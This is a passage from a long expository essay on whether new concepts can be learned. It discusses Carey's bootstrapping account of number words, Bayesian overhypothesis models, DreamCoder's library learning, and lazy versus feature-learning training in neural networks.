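5. She generalises. For any word in her list, the next word refers to sets with one more member. So "five" means one more than four, "six" means one more than five, and "seven" means one more than six.

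Grammar seems to help with the second step. Slovenian has a special form for two things, and children who speak it learn "two" earlier than English-speaking children. Chinese doesn't mark singular and plural, and children who speak it learn "one" later.

According to Carey, the child has not defined "seven" in terms of concepts she had before. The word gets its meaning partly from its place in the list and partly from the counting routine, both of which she had to learn. Much of the process also involves no hypothesis testing, since memorising a list is like memorising a phone number. Carey doesn't claim that a child at this stage understands the natural numbers in general. The child takes about another six months to connect the words with her estimates of quantity, and only later works out that there is no highest number.

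The last step may be less sudden than Carey's description suggests. She now accepts evidence that some children who haven't yet grasped counting know that later words in the list refer to larger sets. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues also found in 2012 that many children who pass Give-N cannot say whether adding one to seven makes eight or nine. This counts against Carey's account, because the fifth step should have given them the answer. They may have learned to count out fish until they reach the word they were given, without yet understanding why this works.

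### Numbers that loop

The best-known objection to bootstrapping is in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2006). It describes three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both conclude that the next word always means one more. Fran then learns the usual words after "nine", but a parent teaches Jan to start again at "none". Jan calls ten cookies "none" and both eleven and twenty-one cookies "one". She still follows the rule, because she moves to the next word for each added cookie. But her numbers repeat in a cycle, like the hours on a clock, so she doesn't have the concept of a natural number.

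Any finite set of observations fits many generalisations. Nelson Goodman's example was "grue", a word for things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. Everything known about emeralds before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Rips and colleagues say the twins have a different problem. Neither has heard of "ten", so "the next word" after "nine" doesn't yet refer to anything, and they aren't choosing between two ways of continuing the list.

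Three further rules would repair the induction. The list must have a first word that never follows another word. Two different words must never have the same next word. And every word on the list must be reachable from the first by repeatedly moving to the next. But these are essentially the axioms Richard Dedekind used to define the natural numbers in 1888. Rips and colleagues conclude that the induction can't give a child the natural numbers unless the child already knows these rules, in which case the child doesn't need the induction.

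Margolis and Laurence replied that Jan's system is possible only if "one" was vague from the start. If "one" means exactly one, it can't also apply to eleven cookies. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, answered with a counting list that loops back at a later point. Jan's "one" to "nine" now keep their normal meanings, but "ten" follows both "nine" and "nineteen". "Ten" therefore means 10, 20, 30 and so on, while each word still means one more than the word before it. They also quote an interview with a real child, aged six years and two months, who thought numbers went up to "million and ninety-nine" and then back to zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but was sure there wasn't.

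Rips and colleagues are right that the induction doesn't produce the concept of a natural number. But Carey claims only that it gives children exact meanings for the words they have already memorised, and in the second story Jan's "seven" means exactly seven. In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (2008), Carey adds that further rounds of bootstrapping lead to the full concept, and that they draw on other abilities, including logic and recursion (applying a rule to its own results). Her reply defends the claim that children acquire the concept SEVEN, but if those other abilities are innate, Fodor could use them to argue against her account of the full concept.

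### Why not some other sequence?

The philosopher Jacob Beck, defending Carey in 2017, set looping lists aside because they are a problem for every theory of induction. Pantsar (2021), in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, agrees about arbitrary loops but thinks the approximate number system raises a more serious version of the problem. That system represents 5 and 6 as further apart than 15 and 16. Children relying on it could end up with number words that cover wider and wider ranges, such as one word for 5 and 6 and another for 7, 8 and 9. Pantsar asks why they don't, since the system is present from birth and has no upper limit, whereas object tracking stops at about four.

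His answer is culture. Children learn number words by playing counting games with people who already use evenly spaced numbers, and this practice shapes how they interpret the words. The order of learning fits this answer, since children know the exact meanings of "five" to "ten" before they connect these words with approximate estimates.

A parrot also generalised in the ordinary way. Alex, an African grey whom Irene Pepperberg had trained for more than 30 years, could use "one" to "six" for sets of objects, though he had learned "three" and "four" first and nobody had taught him to count or recite a list. As Carey recounts, Pepperberg spent about a year teaching him to name the written numerals 7 and 8, without showing him what they stood for. She then taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 smaller than 8. This training was consistent with 7 meaning twenty, but the first time someone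 showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he gave his word for seven. Shown eight, he said seven and immediately corrected himself. Asked to pick out the set of seven or eight blocks from among others, he was right 11 times out of 12.

Carey argues that Alex's past experience narrowed his guess, since all the numbers he had learned were one apart. He had received no feedback on what "seven" meant, so he wasn't choosing among hypotheses by testing them against examples. Alex was one bird with extraordinary training, and Carey doesn't know which of his innate systems he relied on. But the case shows that a learner can work out exact quantities from the order of number symbols without first knowing Dedekind's axioms.

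### Could language do the work without counting?

Spelke agrees with Carey that children learn the natural numbers but denies that counting is central. She proposes that children use natural language to combine the approximate number system with the systems that represent objects as members of kinds. On her account, a child who learns how nouns, number words and phrases such as "three dogs" work can discover exact number from them without instruction. The title of Spelke's *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* (2011) states the choice. If she is right, SEVEN may be a new combination of innate materials (grade 1), which Fodor's 1975 argument allows.

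Spelke has evidence that the approximate system is involved early. Children who knew the first three number words but couldn't yet count showed a brain response when they heard the wrong number word for a picture, and the response was stronger when the number was further off. Six- and seven-year-olds who practised comparing or adding clouds of dots did better at written arithmetic afterwards than children who practised on brightness or length. Carey replies that results from children who can already count don't show how two-year-olds learn to count. She also argues that the approximate system has no representation of exactly one, so a child can't learn from it that neighbouring number words differ by exactly one.

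People without a count list offer a better test. If language were enough, adults everywhere should have exact number concepts. Carey cites studies of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with no count list, who showed no sign of exact number concepts above about four. Spelke notes that other researchers dispute these reports. Carey also cites homesigners, deaf people who grow up without a shared sign language and invent their own gestures. They live in societies that count, but they showed no sign of exact concepts for large numbers either. Spelke would also expect this result, because homesigners lack a conventional language as well as a count list. The evidence from the Pirahã is therefore crucial, and for now it favours Carey. Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo (2024), in *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge components*, also question Spelke's theory, because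 they doubt that language is the medium in which the innate systems combine.

### Does "one more" already contain the answer?

Georges Rey, who distinguished the concepts a mind could express from those a person can currently use, also objected to the fourth step of bootstrapping, in which the child must notice that a set of three has one more member than a set of two. Rey argued that to notice this, she must already have the successor function, the rule that takes every number to the next one. If so, the account is circular.

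Carey answers that the child only has to compare sets of one, two, three and perhaps four objects, which her innate systems let her do. The successor function generates an infinite series, but the child generalises only that if counting a set ends on some word, counting it again with one more object will end on the next word. This generalisation is about a short list of words she has memorised, so she can make it without the idea of an infinite series.

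Rey also objected that an analogy can't create anything, because it needs two structures that already exist. Carey agrees that it needs them, but says that the child built both during the previous year and a half. Lance Rips and Susan Hespos argued similarly that if children can get from the old concepts to the new ones, it should be possible to translate the new into the old. In her 2011 reply, Carey called the process "language construction, not translation". On her account, a child can use her old concepts to set up a counting system without being able to express the meaning of "seven" in those concepts.

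These replies address the charge of circularity but leave open whether SEVEN could be defined from an infant's resources. Attempts to program number learning bear directly on that question.

### Two programs that learn to count

In 2012 Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published a model that learns number words by Bayesian inference. It learns from sets of one to ten objects, each paired with the right word. Small numbers are much more common in this data, as they are in parents' speech. The model builds hypotheses from 15 primitives, including concepts for sets of one, two, three and four, an operation that removes an object from a set, the "next word" relation and recursion. Shorter hypotheses get a higher prior, and those that use recursion get a penalty.

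After evaluating more than 11,000 hypotheses, the model arrives at a counting function. If a set has one member, the function returns "one". Otherwise, it removes one member, applies itself to the remaining set and returns the number word that follows the result. For a set of three, it removes two objects, one at a time, and returns "one" for the object that remains. It then moves forward two words, to "two" and then "three". Before arriving at this function, the model passes through the one-knower, two-knower and three-knower stages in the right order.

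Piantadosi and his co-authors say that the novelty comes from combination, so their model gains no expressive power. Carey doubts that it describes children. The programmers picked out the 15 relevant primitives in advance, whereas a child would have to find them among everything else she knows. The model also learns each number word separately, so knowing "two" plays no part in working out how to count. Alex could not have learned this way, because he had no memorised list to supply the next word. *The algorithmic origins of counting* (Piantadosi, 2023) extends the model and responds to several criticisms of it.

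Das, Cheyette and colleagues try to implement Carey's account as a program in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*. They describe a child's knowledge of number as a set of types in the programming sense, where each type is a collection of possible states and the operations that apply to them. The learner starts with one type for tracked objects, whose states run from x to xxxx, and another for approximate quantities. It also has an unfinished type for the number words, which have an order but no meanings.

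At the three-knower stage, the steps from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three" each match the addition of one object. The learner can now store its knowledge more compactly, as the word list, the meaning of "one" and the rule that each step adds one. The rule fails after "four", because the type for tracked objects has no state for five objects (xxxxx). The learner invents a new type whose states are the number words and defines "five" as add(four, one), so it no longer has to picture five objects to represent five.

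The model scores each system of representation, L, on a range of number tasks, T, at time t:

U = γ₁(t)·A(L; T) − γ₂·Cₘ(L) − γ₃·C_c(L; T) − γ₄

Here A is accuracy, Cₘ is the effort of remembering the system, C_c is the effort of computing answers with it, and the γs are weights. The weight on accuracy rises with time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-knower's system has an accuracy of 0.1 and a total effort of 0.1, and a three-knower's has 0.3 and 0.4. If accuracy has a weight of 1, the one-knower's system scores 0 and the three-knower's scores −0.1. If the weight rises to 4, the one-knower's system scores 0.3 and the three-knower's scores 0.8.

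A separate discovery cost controls how likely the model is to propose a new system in the first place. The rule for counting is easy to remember but hard to find, so a three-knower may take a long time to hit on it. The models therefore differ in two of their predictions, and on both of them the evidence favours Das and colleagues:

| | 2012 model | Das and colleagues | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
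| When can a learner grasp counting? | After any stage, depending on the penalty for recursion | Only from the three-knower stage on | Only from the three-knower stage on |
| Does extra practice in counting one to three help a three-knower? | No, because she already knows those words | Yes, because it helps her find the analogy | Yes, in a 2020 experiment |

A two-knower can match only one step, from one to two, and one step isn't yet a pattern. But in the 2012 model, a two-knower could work out the general rule for counting if the penalty for recursion were small enough. Researchers haven't seen two-knowers do this, even in cultures where children learn to count much later and should by then be better at noticing recursion in general.

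Das and colleagues knew these findings when they built their model, and they made the discovery cost depend on practice, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also call the model a prototype in which only the direction of an effect matters, not its size. But the model may explain why children pass Give-N and still fail the question about eight or nine, a result that is puzzling for Carey. In the model, a child who has just learned to count works out seven plus one by counting up from one, which is so laborious that she often gives up and guesses.

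### Does inventing a type answer Fodor?

Das and colleagues believe their model overcomes Fodor's objection. Earlier models put everything needed for counting into one space that the learner could search from the start. Their model has innate number systems, which are easy to use but limited, and a general ability to define new types, which is unlimited but hard to use. The learner uses the count list, which children get from their culture, as a clue to which type to define.

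Fodor would not have accepted this. The learner can define recursive types from the start, and "seven" requires only a recursive type over an ordered list of words. The working program searches a fixed set of 75 systems of representation, and the one that can count is among them from the start, just as SMALL OR RED was in the table before the learner saw a card. The model explains why a child reaches that system from the three-knower stage and not before, but it doesn't show that she has become able to represent something her mind could not, even in principle, have represented earlier.

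Still, the ability to define recursive types is not a concept of number, and saying that an infant has it is very different from saying that she was born with the concept SEVEN. In this respect, Das and colleagues improve on the 2012 model, which started with explicit concepts for sets of one to four.

Whether SEVEN is a new primitive or a new combination therefore depends on what logic infants have. Gottlob Frege showed that arithmetic follows from logic together with the principle that sets have the same number if their members match one to one. If infants could use that much logic in thought, they could in principle compose SEVEN without learning to count. Carey guesses that they can't, because she thinks innate logic is mostly built into particular mental processes and isn't available for forming new thoughts. By 2014 her laboratory had studied the question for four years without finding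 an answer. She says that if her guess is wrong, she will give up the claim that learning to count increases expressive power but keep her account of how children learn to count.

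## Can a Bayesian learner change its own space of hypotheses?

In the "dax" example, the cards could not add a fifth hypothesis to the learner's four. In many Bayesian models, the researcher chooses both the hypotheses and their prior probabilities in advance. The researcher specifies less in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns both particular facts and the general assumptions that guide how it learns them. Other programs go further and build their own vocabulary for stating hypotheses.

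### Bags of marbles

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, illustrate the idea with an example from Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws a black marble from a new bag. She will expect the rest of that bag to be black, although she could have inferred little from one marble without seeing the other bags. She has learned that each bag holds marbles of one colour. Goodman called this kind of general assumption an overhypothesis.

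Their model has three levels. The lowest is the share of black marbles in each bag. The middle level describes how uniform bags tend to be and how common black is across the whole stack. The researchers supply the top level, which is a prior over those two general facts. The model infers the lower two levels together from the observed marbles.

With two colours, a Beta distribution can represent the middle level. A learner with a Beta(a, b) prior reasons as if she had already drawn a black marbles and b white ones from every new bag. Her probability that the next marble is black is

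(a + black marbles drawn) / (a + b + all marbles drawn)

If most bags hold a single colour, she might arrive at a prior such as Beta(0.1, 0.1). After drawing one black marble from a new bag, she would then give the next one a probability of 1.1/1.2, about 0.92, of being black. If most bags are about half black and half white, she might arrive at Beta(5, 5), and after the same draw the probability would be only 6/11, about 0.55.

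She can learn which prior is right by drawing two marbles from each bag. Suppose she considers only these two priors and thinks them equally likely. The second marble matches the first with probability 0.92 under one prior and 0.55 under the other, so every matching pair multiplies the odds in favour of Beta(0.1, 0.1) by about 1.68. After ten matching pairs, the odds are about 180 to 1. If she drew only one marble from each bag, she would learn nothing about uniformity, because both priors give each colour an even chance. Kemp and colleagues likewise found that their model, which considers a continuous range of priors, learned most about bags in general from a fixed number of marbles when they were drawn two per bag from as many bags as possible.

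In one simulation, the model received data from ten bags of white marbles and ten bags of black marbles, then one black marble from a new bag. It estimated that 99 per cent of the marbles in the new bag were black. A model with a fixed prior estimated 75 per cent, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags contained.

The model can also learn about bags in general before it learns much about any one bag. Kemp and colleagues gave it one pair of marbles from each of 32 bags: 22 pairs were mixed, five were white and five were black. Its estimate of how varied bags tend to be became fairly certain, but its estimates of each bag's contents remained uncertain. Children might likewise learn abstract knowledge quickly from many observations that they only half understand. This matters for arguments about innateness because psychologists often take such knowledge to be innate when it appears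 very early in life.

### How children learn to use shape

Three-year-olds tend to extend a new noun to objects of the same shape, a habit called the shape bias. It works like an overhypothesis, with categories in place of bags and shapes in place of colours. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith, Jones and colleagues tested whether children could learn it early. Eight children, 17 months old at the start, played once a week for seven weeks with objects from four made-up categories, such as "zup" and "wif". The two objects in each category had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. Eight other children had no training.

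Each test offered three objects, one matching the original in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so a child choosing at random would pick the shape match 33 per cent of the time. Trained children chose it 88 per cent of the time for names they had practised and 70 per cent for new names and objects. Untrained children chose it 36 and 34 per cent of the time on the same tests. Parents reported that the trained children also learned an average of 41 object names at home over eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups didn't differ in how many other words they learned.

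When Kemp and colleagues gave their model data based on the same eight training objects, it too preferred shape matches for both old and new names. But the model doesn't explain a second experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which one group of children saw the same pairs of objects but the experimenter never named them. These children chose the shape match 62 per cent of the time with the training objects, but only 32 per cent with new ones. The model predicts that they would learn the general rule if they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood this, or that names need a special role in the model.

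These experiments had only eight children in each group. Abdelrahim and Frank's *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, confirmed that the bias exists but also found signs of publication bias and very large differences between studies. It found no evidence that the bias changes with age, and most of the studies tested English-speaking children. The evidence therefore can't show where the bias normally comes from, although Smith and colleagues' results suggest that training can produce it.

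Kemp and colleagues' model learns that shape is the property to rely on. It doesn't learn the concept SHAPE, because they gave it shape, colour and texture as separate properties, with room for ten values of each, including values absent from the training objects.

An extended version comes closer to learning a new concept. It sorts categories into broader kinds and infers how many kinds there are. Given two examples of each of two solid and two non-solid categories, it found two kinds, then generalised by shape for solid things and by material for non-solid ones. This resembles discovering the difference between objects and substances. But the prior gave some probability to every possible grouping from the start.

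### Trees, rings and lines

In 2008, Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum applied the same approach to the overall structure of a subject. Biologists arrange species in a tree, but a tree suits colours badly, because red shades into violet and the colours form a ring. Kemp and Tenenbaum's model receives data D, such as a table of animals and their features. It looks for a form F (a tree, say) and a particular structure S of that form (one specific tree of animals), using

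P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The first factor measures how well the structure predicts the data, the second is the prior probability of the structure given the form, and the third is the prior probability of the form. The model selected a tree for animals, a ring for colours and a line for the voting records of US Supreme Court judges.

However, the model could select only from a list of forms, each generated by a rule that Kemp and Tenenbaum had written. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018) point out in *The emergence of organizing structure in conceptual representation* that the model had every form as explicit knowledge before it received any data. Their own model has no such list. It searches a broad range of ways to connect the items and favors those with few connections, so a tree can emerge without a built-in description of trees.

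The newer model does without a large piece of built-in knowledge, but it is less clear what it has acquired. It ends up with animals connected in a tree, but has no separate symbol for trees in general that it could reuse in other thoughts. If a concept is a reusable unit of thought, the model has organised its knowledge as a tree without acquiring the concept TREE.

### Programs that name their own parts

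DreamCoder, a system that solves problems by writing short programs, does build reusable units. It starts with a small programming language and adds to it. As Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe it, the system repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of problems. It tries the most probable programs first, with a neural network to guide the search.
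2. It rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms to find pieces that they share. It names a piece and adds it to a library if doing so makes the library and the solutions shorter overall.
3. It makes up new problems by running random programs from the library, solves them, and trains the neural network on these and on its earlier solutions.

In one test, DreamCoder learned to sort lists of numbers. It first added to its library a function that keeps only the items in a list that meet some condition. It used this to build a function that finds the largest number, and then one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. That program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original language, the same program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force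 search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

A smaller example shows why names shorten the search so much. Suppose a language has ten functions and a problem needs a program of twelve calls in a row. There are 10¹² such programs, and a computer that tries a million a second would take more than eleven days to try them all. If the solution repeats the same four calls three times, and the learner has already named that group of four as a new function, the language has eleven functions and the solution has only three calls. There are 11³ = 1,331 programs of three calls, which the computer can try in about a millisecond.

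If all programs of a given length are equally likely, the name raises the prior probability of the solution from one in a trillion to one in 1,331. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure of possession, the learner now needs about 10 bits of outside information to pick out the solution, down from about 40. But the probability was never zero, because the learner could always have written the solution out in full.

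Adding a name also makes problems that don't need it harder, because there are more programs to search. With eleven functions, there are about three times as many twelve-call programs as with ten. DreamCoder limits this effect by naming only pieces that save more than they add, and by using its neural network to skip unlikely functions. Ellis and colleagues tested versions without the library or without the network, and both solved fewer new problems than the full system.

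Before training, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of 108 text-editing problems, such as turning a full name into initials, within ten minutes. After training, it solved 79.6 per cent. In another test, it started with arithmetic and general list functions and learned 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It first built the basic operations of vector algebra and then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

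DreamCoder is better described as having learned the mathematical pattern than as having acquired the concept GRAVITY. On the causal theory of meaning, acquiring that concept would require a link to gravity in the world, and DreamCoder had only tables of numbers.

More recent systems apply library learning to proofs. *VeriBase* (2026) concerns software verification, where a library needs both functions and theorems about what those functions do. It also describes a related system, DreamProver, which proves a set of training theorems and turns useful intermediate results into a library for later proofs. These results save effort as the sorting functions do, because a later proof can cite each one in a single step.

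People reuse pieces of earlier solutions too, but DreamCoder only partly predicts which ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which researchers also had to assume that people prefer solutions that take less physical effort. The paper also points out that DreamCoder looks for shared pieces in a collection of finished solutions, whereas the learners in the paper form abstractions as they go, without knowing which tasks will come next.

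### Is the top level always fixed?

A defender of Fodor can reply that none of these learners has changed its space of hypotheses, because Kemp and colleagues supplied the top-level prior for the marbles and Ellis and colleagues supplied DreamCoder's first language. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that a model with only one level of learning could make the same predictions about individual bags if someone gave it the right, very complicated prior. Adding levels lets the researcher start with simpler assumptions, but Kemp and colleagues accept that no learner can create overhypotheses "out of thin air".

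Searching for the language itself doesn't avoid the problem. DreamCoder has to solve some tasks before it can look for pieces that the solutions share. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) instead studies directly whether there is a library that makes every task in a set solvable. But a program that searches for libraries still needs a definition of what counts as a possible library.

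Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that this must be true of any learner whose learning can be explained. She distinguishes a latent hypothesis space, which contains everything the learner could represent, from an explicit one, which contains what it is actually representing and evaluating. Her analogy is an English typewriter with unlimited paper. Its latent space includes *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian, and its explicit space consists of the pages typed so far. People can read, edit or burn only the typed pages.

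Any explanation of how a learner adds a hypothesis to its latent space must describe a process, and that process determines in advance which hypotheses the learner could add. These hypotheses form a larger latent space that was there from the start. For example, a workshop that can fit Cyrillic keys to the typewriter makes Russian poems possible, but the workshop and typewriter together could already produce them. Perfors argues that the only alternative to such a process is for hypotheses to appear at random, with no explanation. She therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". Every learner has a fixed latent space, but having a concept in the ordinary sense means being able to use it, and a learner can use only the concepts in its explicit space.

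Perfors also explains how a hypothesis can become explicit before the learner tests it. The learner builds it from primitives at another level, as a typist produces a page by pressing keys. These primitives needn't be concepts that the learner can think about or put into words. Like the simpler computations that Rule and Piantadosi propose, they could be innate without CARBURETOR being innate.

Perfors's argument about the latent space is convincing, partly because she defines the space so broadly that it cannot grow. But this also means we learn little about any particular learner from knowing that its latent space never grows. DreamCoder's sorting program was in its latent space from the beginning, but without the library, DreamCoder would have needed longer than the age of the universe to find it. To predict what a learner will come to think, researchers need to know how large the latent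 space is, how strongly the prior favours some parts of it, and how far the learner can search in the time it has. Perfors raises all three questions, and library learning addresses the last most directly.

### Which new concepts do these models explain?

Library learning clearly produces new combinations of old concepts (grade 1). DreamCoder built its function for finding the nth largest number from functions it already had. Researchers in this field often call any named function a primitive, meaning only that a program can use it as a single unit. A named function is still defined in terms of other functions, so it isn't a primitive concept in Fodor's sense.

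New primitives (grade 2) are harder to judge. The best candidates are the two kinds in the extended marble model, because the model builds them from numerical settings, which it can't use as concepts, rather than from other kinds. Each kind is therefore new relative to the explicit space, where it isn't a combination of earlier concepts, but it adds nothing to the latent space. So neither this model nor DreamCoder gains expressive power in principle, which is the gain Fodor argued in 1975 was impossible.

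DreamCoder's best-known discoveries were already familiar to people, but a similar system could add to its library a function that no programmer had thought of. Since the function would be ordinary code, people could study it and perhaps learn to use it, which would make it a grade 3 concept. An alien concept (grade 4) is less likely, because every function in the library is defined in a language that people designed. Such definitions can still be hard to follow. Ellis and colleagues describe even the 32-call sorting program as "long and cryptic", and a function with many more layers beneath it could be much harder to understand.

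## Does training give a neural network new concepts or select among old ones?

Engineers fix a neural network's architecture before training starts: how many layers it has, how many units are in each layer (a unit computes one number of an activation) and which units connect to which. Training then changes only the weights, so every function the network could come to compute corresponds to a setting of the weights that was possible from the start. Rule and Piantadosi explain how this fits Fodor's 1975 argument. Each setting is a hypothesis about how to turn inputs into outputs, and training uses data to choose one. On this nativist reading, training only selects among existing concepts.

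Training does select from a fixed space of possible weight settings. But every learner has a fixed latent space, as Perfors argued, so this reveals little about what a particular network learns. A more informative question is whether a trained network's features already existed in its random initial weights, so that training only strengthened some of them, or whether training produced them.

### Representations built from parts that represent nothing

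Fodor had a separate objection to connectionism, the approach in psychology that models the mind with neural networks. Connectionists say that a representation is distributed over many units. He argued that if those units are neurons, connectionism only describes how brains implement thought, and if they are representations, connectionists are building concepts out of simpler ones, which philosophers had failed to do for words like "paint".

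Shea (2016), in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, replies that units can carry information without representing anything. A unit carries information about rain if rain is more or less probable when the unit is active. Almost everything carries information about many other things, so all sides agree that representation requires more. One of Shea's examples is a network that classifies colours from 12 measurements of reflected light. The network receives each measurement as eight binary digits, one per input unit, for a total of 96 units, and a single digit doesn't represent anything by itself.

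His main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Its designers specified only the input text and the correct output sounds. Before training, the activations of its middle layer showed no relevant grouping. Afterwards they fell into two clusters, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the network used the difference to produce the right sound. By Fodor's own causal theory of meaning, the clusters plausibly represent vowels and consonants. But nothing in the network defines a vowel as a complicated property of strings of letters.

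According to Shea, Fodor overlooked such cases because he assumed that psychology can explain a new representation only as a rational step from the contents of older ones, such as confirming a hypothesis. Training instead adjusts each weight according to the current activations and the size of the error, using a rule that doesn't refer to vowels. But training also differs from a blow to the head, because the network learns the difference between vowels and consonants from words that contain them.

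Shea finds the same pattern in a theory of how infants learn faces. Newborns prefer to look at moving patterns of blobs arranged roughly like a face. This preference gives a second system views of real faces, from which it learns to recognise particular people, such as John. If the theory is right, the infant gains a representation of John that isn't composed of representations of blobs.

Shea's argument shows that a representation can be learned without a rational process that builds it from older ones, a possibility that Fodor's case for innateness ruled out. The argument doesn't affect Fodor's 1975 claim about expressive power, since NETtalk's architecture always allowed weights that separate vowels from consonants. NETtalk also doesn't clearly have the concept VOWEL, since it could use its clusters only for pronunciation. Shea deliberately applies his argument to simpler representations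 as well as to concepts.

### Training with fixed features

The mathematics of training makes the idea of selection precise. In what researchers call the lazy regime, the weights barely move, and the network behaves like its linear expansion around the initial weights:

h̄(w) = h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the initial weights, w for the current weights and h(w₀) for the output of the untrained network. Dh(w₀) gives the rate at which the output changes as each weight moves away from its initial value. These rates depend on the input and act as the network's features. They stay fixed at their values at w₀, so training can change only how much each feature contributes to the output.

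Consider a network with a single unit, f(x) = a·max(0, x − b), which starts with a = 1 and b = 2. Its output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises. If the target output is zero up to x = 5 and then rises, ordinary training can move b to 5. The linear expansion, however, is a(x − 2) − (b − 2) for x above 2 and zero below, so its only break stays at 2 whatever the values of a and b. A lazy network with thousands of units can still approximate a bend at 5, but only through the kind of selection the nativist describes, by giving more weight to units whose bends were already near 5.

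In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the features themselves change, as the bend does when b moves from 2 to 5.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, because tiny changes to the weights can then fit the data. They used this scaling to compare the regimes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A standard image network classified 91.0 per cent of new photographs correctly, while a linearised version of it classified only 56.7 per cent correctly. For a second design, the figures were 89.7 and 61.7 per cent.

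These gaps overstate the value of learning features. The linearised networks also did badly on the photographs they were trained on, so they scored lower partly because training couldn't fit them well to the data. Other methods with fixed features reached 82.3 and 84.2 per cent. A lot of image recognition is therefore possible by selection alone, though the networks that learned features still did best.

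The difference is larger for some abstract concepts. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares the regimes on judging whether two symbols are the same. A unit can detect a difference between symbols that were not in its training data if its weights for the first symbol are the exact negatives of its weights for the second, because identical symbols then cancel out. Rich networks can develop such weights, and after training on enough symbols they reached the best possible accuracy on new ones. Lazy networks cannot, and they relied instead on statistical associations, which took much more data to learn, especially when each symbol was a long list of numbers.

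Theorists have proved that networks with the usual random initial weights become lazy as their layers grow infinitely wide. Real networks have finite width, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that they often operate far from the lazy limit. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between lazy training and feature learning. A network's position on it depends on the scale of the initial weights in each layer, with smaller weights favouring feature learning. So a network can partly select its features and partly create them. Chizat and colleagues conclude that the wide networks that perform well are far from purely lazy.

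### How a network comes to tell animals from plants

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations of feature learning exactly for a very simple network. It has two layers, each of which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties, such as whether it can move or fly. A single layer could compute every function that the two layers can, but the extra layer changes how the network learns.

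A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the statistics of items and properties down into separate distinctions, such as animal versus plant and bird versus fish. Each distinction has a strength s, which measures how much of the data it accounts for. If the initial weights are small and random, the network's grasp of a distinction grows as

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

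where a₀ is its small initial value, t is time and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The value rises from a₀ towards s, and it reaches half of s at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned a distinction of strength 3 at about 1.3τ and one of strength 1 at about 3.5τ. The table gives the percentage learned at other times, with a one-layer network for comparison.

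| Time | Two layers, strength 3 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

A two-layer network almost finishes learning the stronger distinction before it makes much progress on the weaker one. Smaller initial weights make each step of learning shorter compared with the delay before it. A one-layer network learns both distinctions at the same pace, without steps.

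When data are hierarchical, broad distinctions are stronger than fine ones. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and individual species last. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children, who also tend to learn broad distinctions first, and whose ideas can stay the same for a long time before changing abruptly.

The model also explains how a learner can come to believe something that no experience suggested, as when some children think that worms have bones. Once the network has separated animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it treats a canary and a salmon alike. If they are the only animals in the data and only the canary flies, the network gives the salmon a score of one-half for flying. The score falls to zero when the network learns to separate birds from fish. A one-layer network never makes this temporary error.

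The comparison works less well for names. People learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", more quickly than "animal" or "robin", whereas for an ordinary hierarchy the model always learns the broadest level fastest. Saxe and colleagues show that the model can learn the middle level fastest if categories at that level are especially different from one another. They also point out that the naming studies tested older participants than the studies of early categories.

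In one respect, the formula supports nativism. If a₀ were exactly zero, a(t) would stay at zero, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero never gains probability. Random initial weights give every distinction a small nonzero value, so in a sense ANIMAL was there before training. But they give countless meaningless groupings similar values, and the data determine which values grow and how far.

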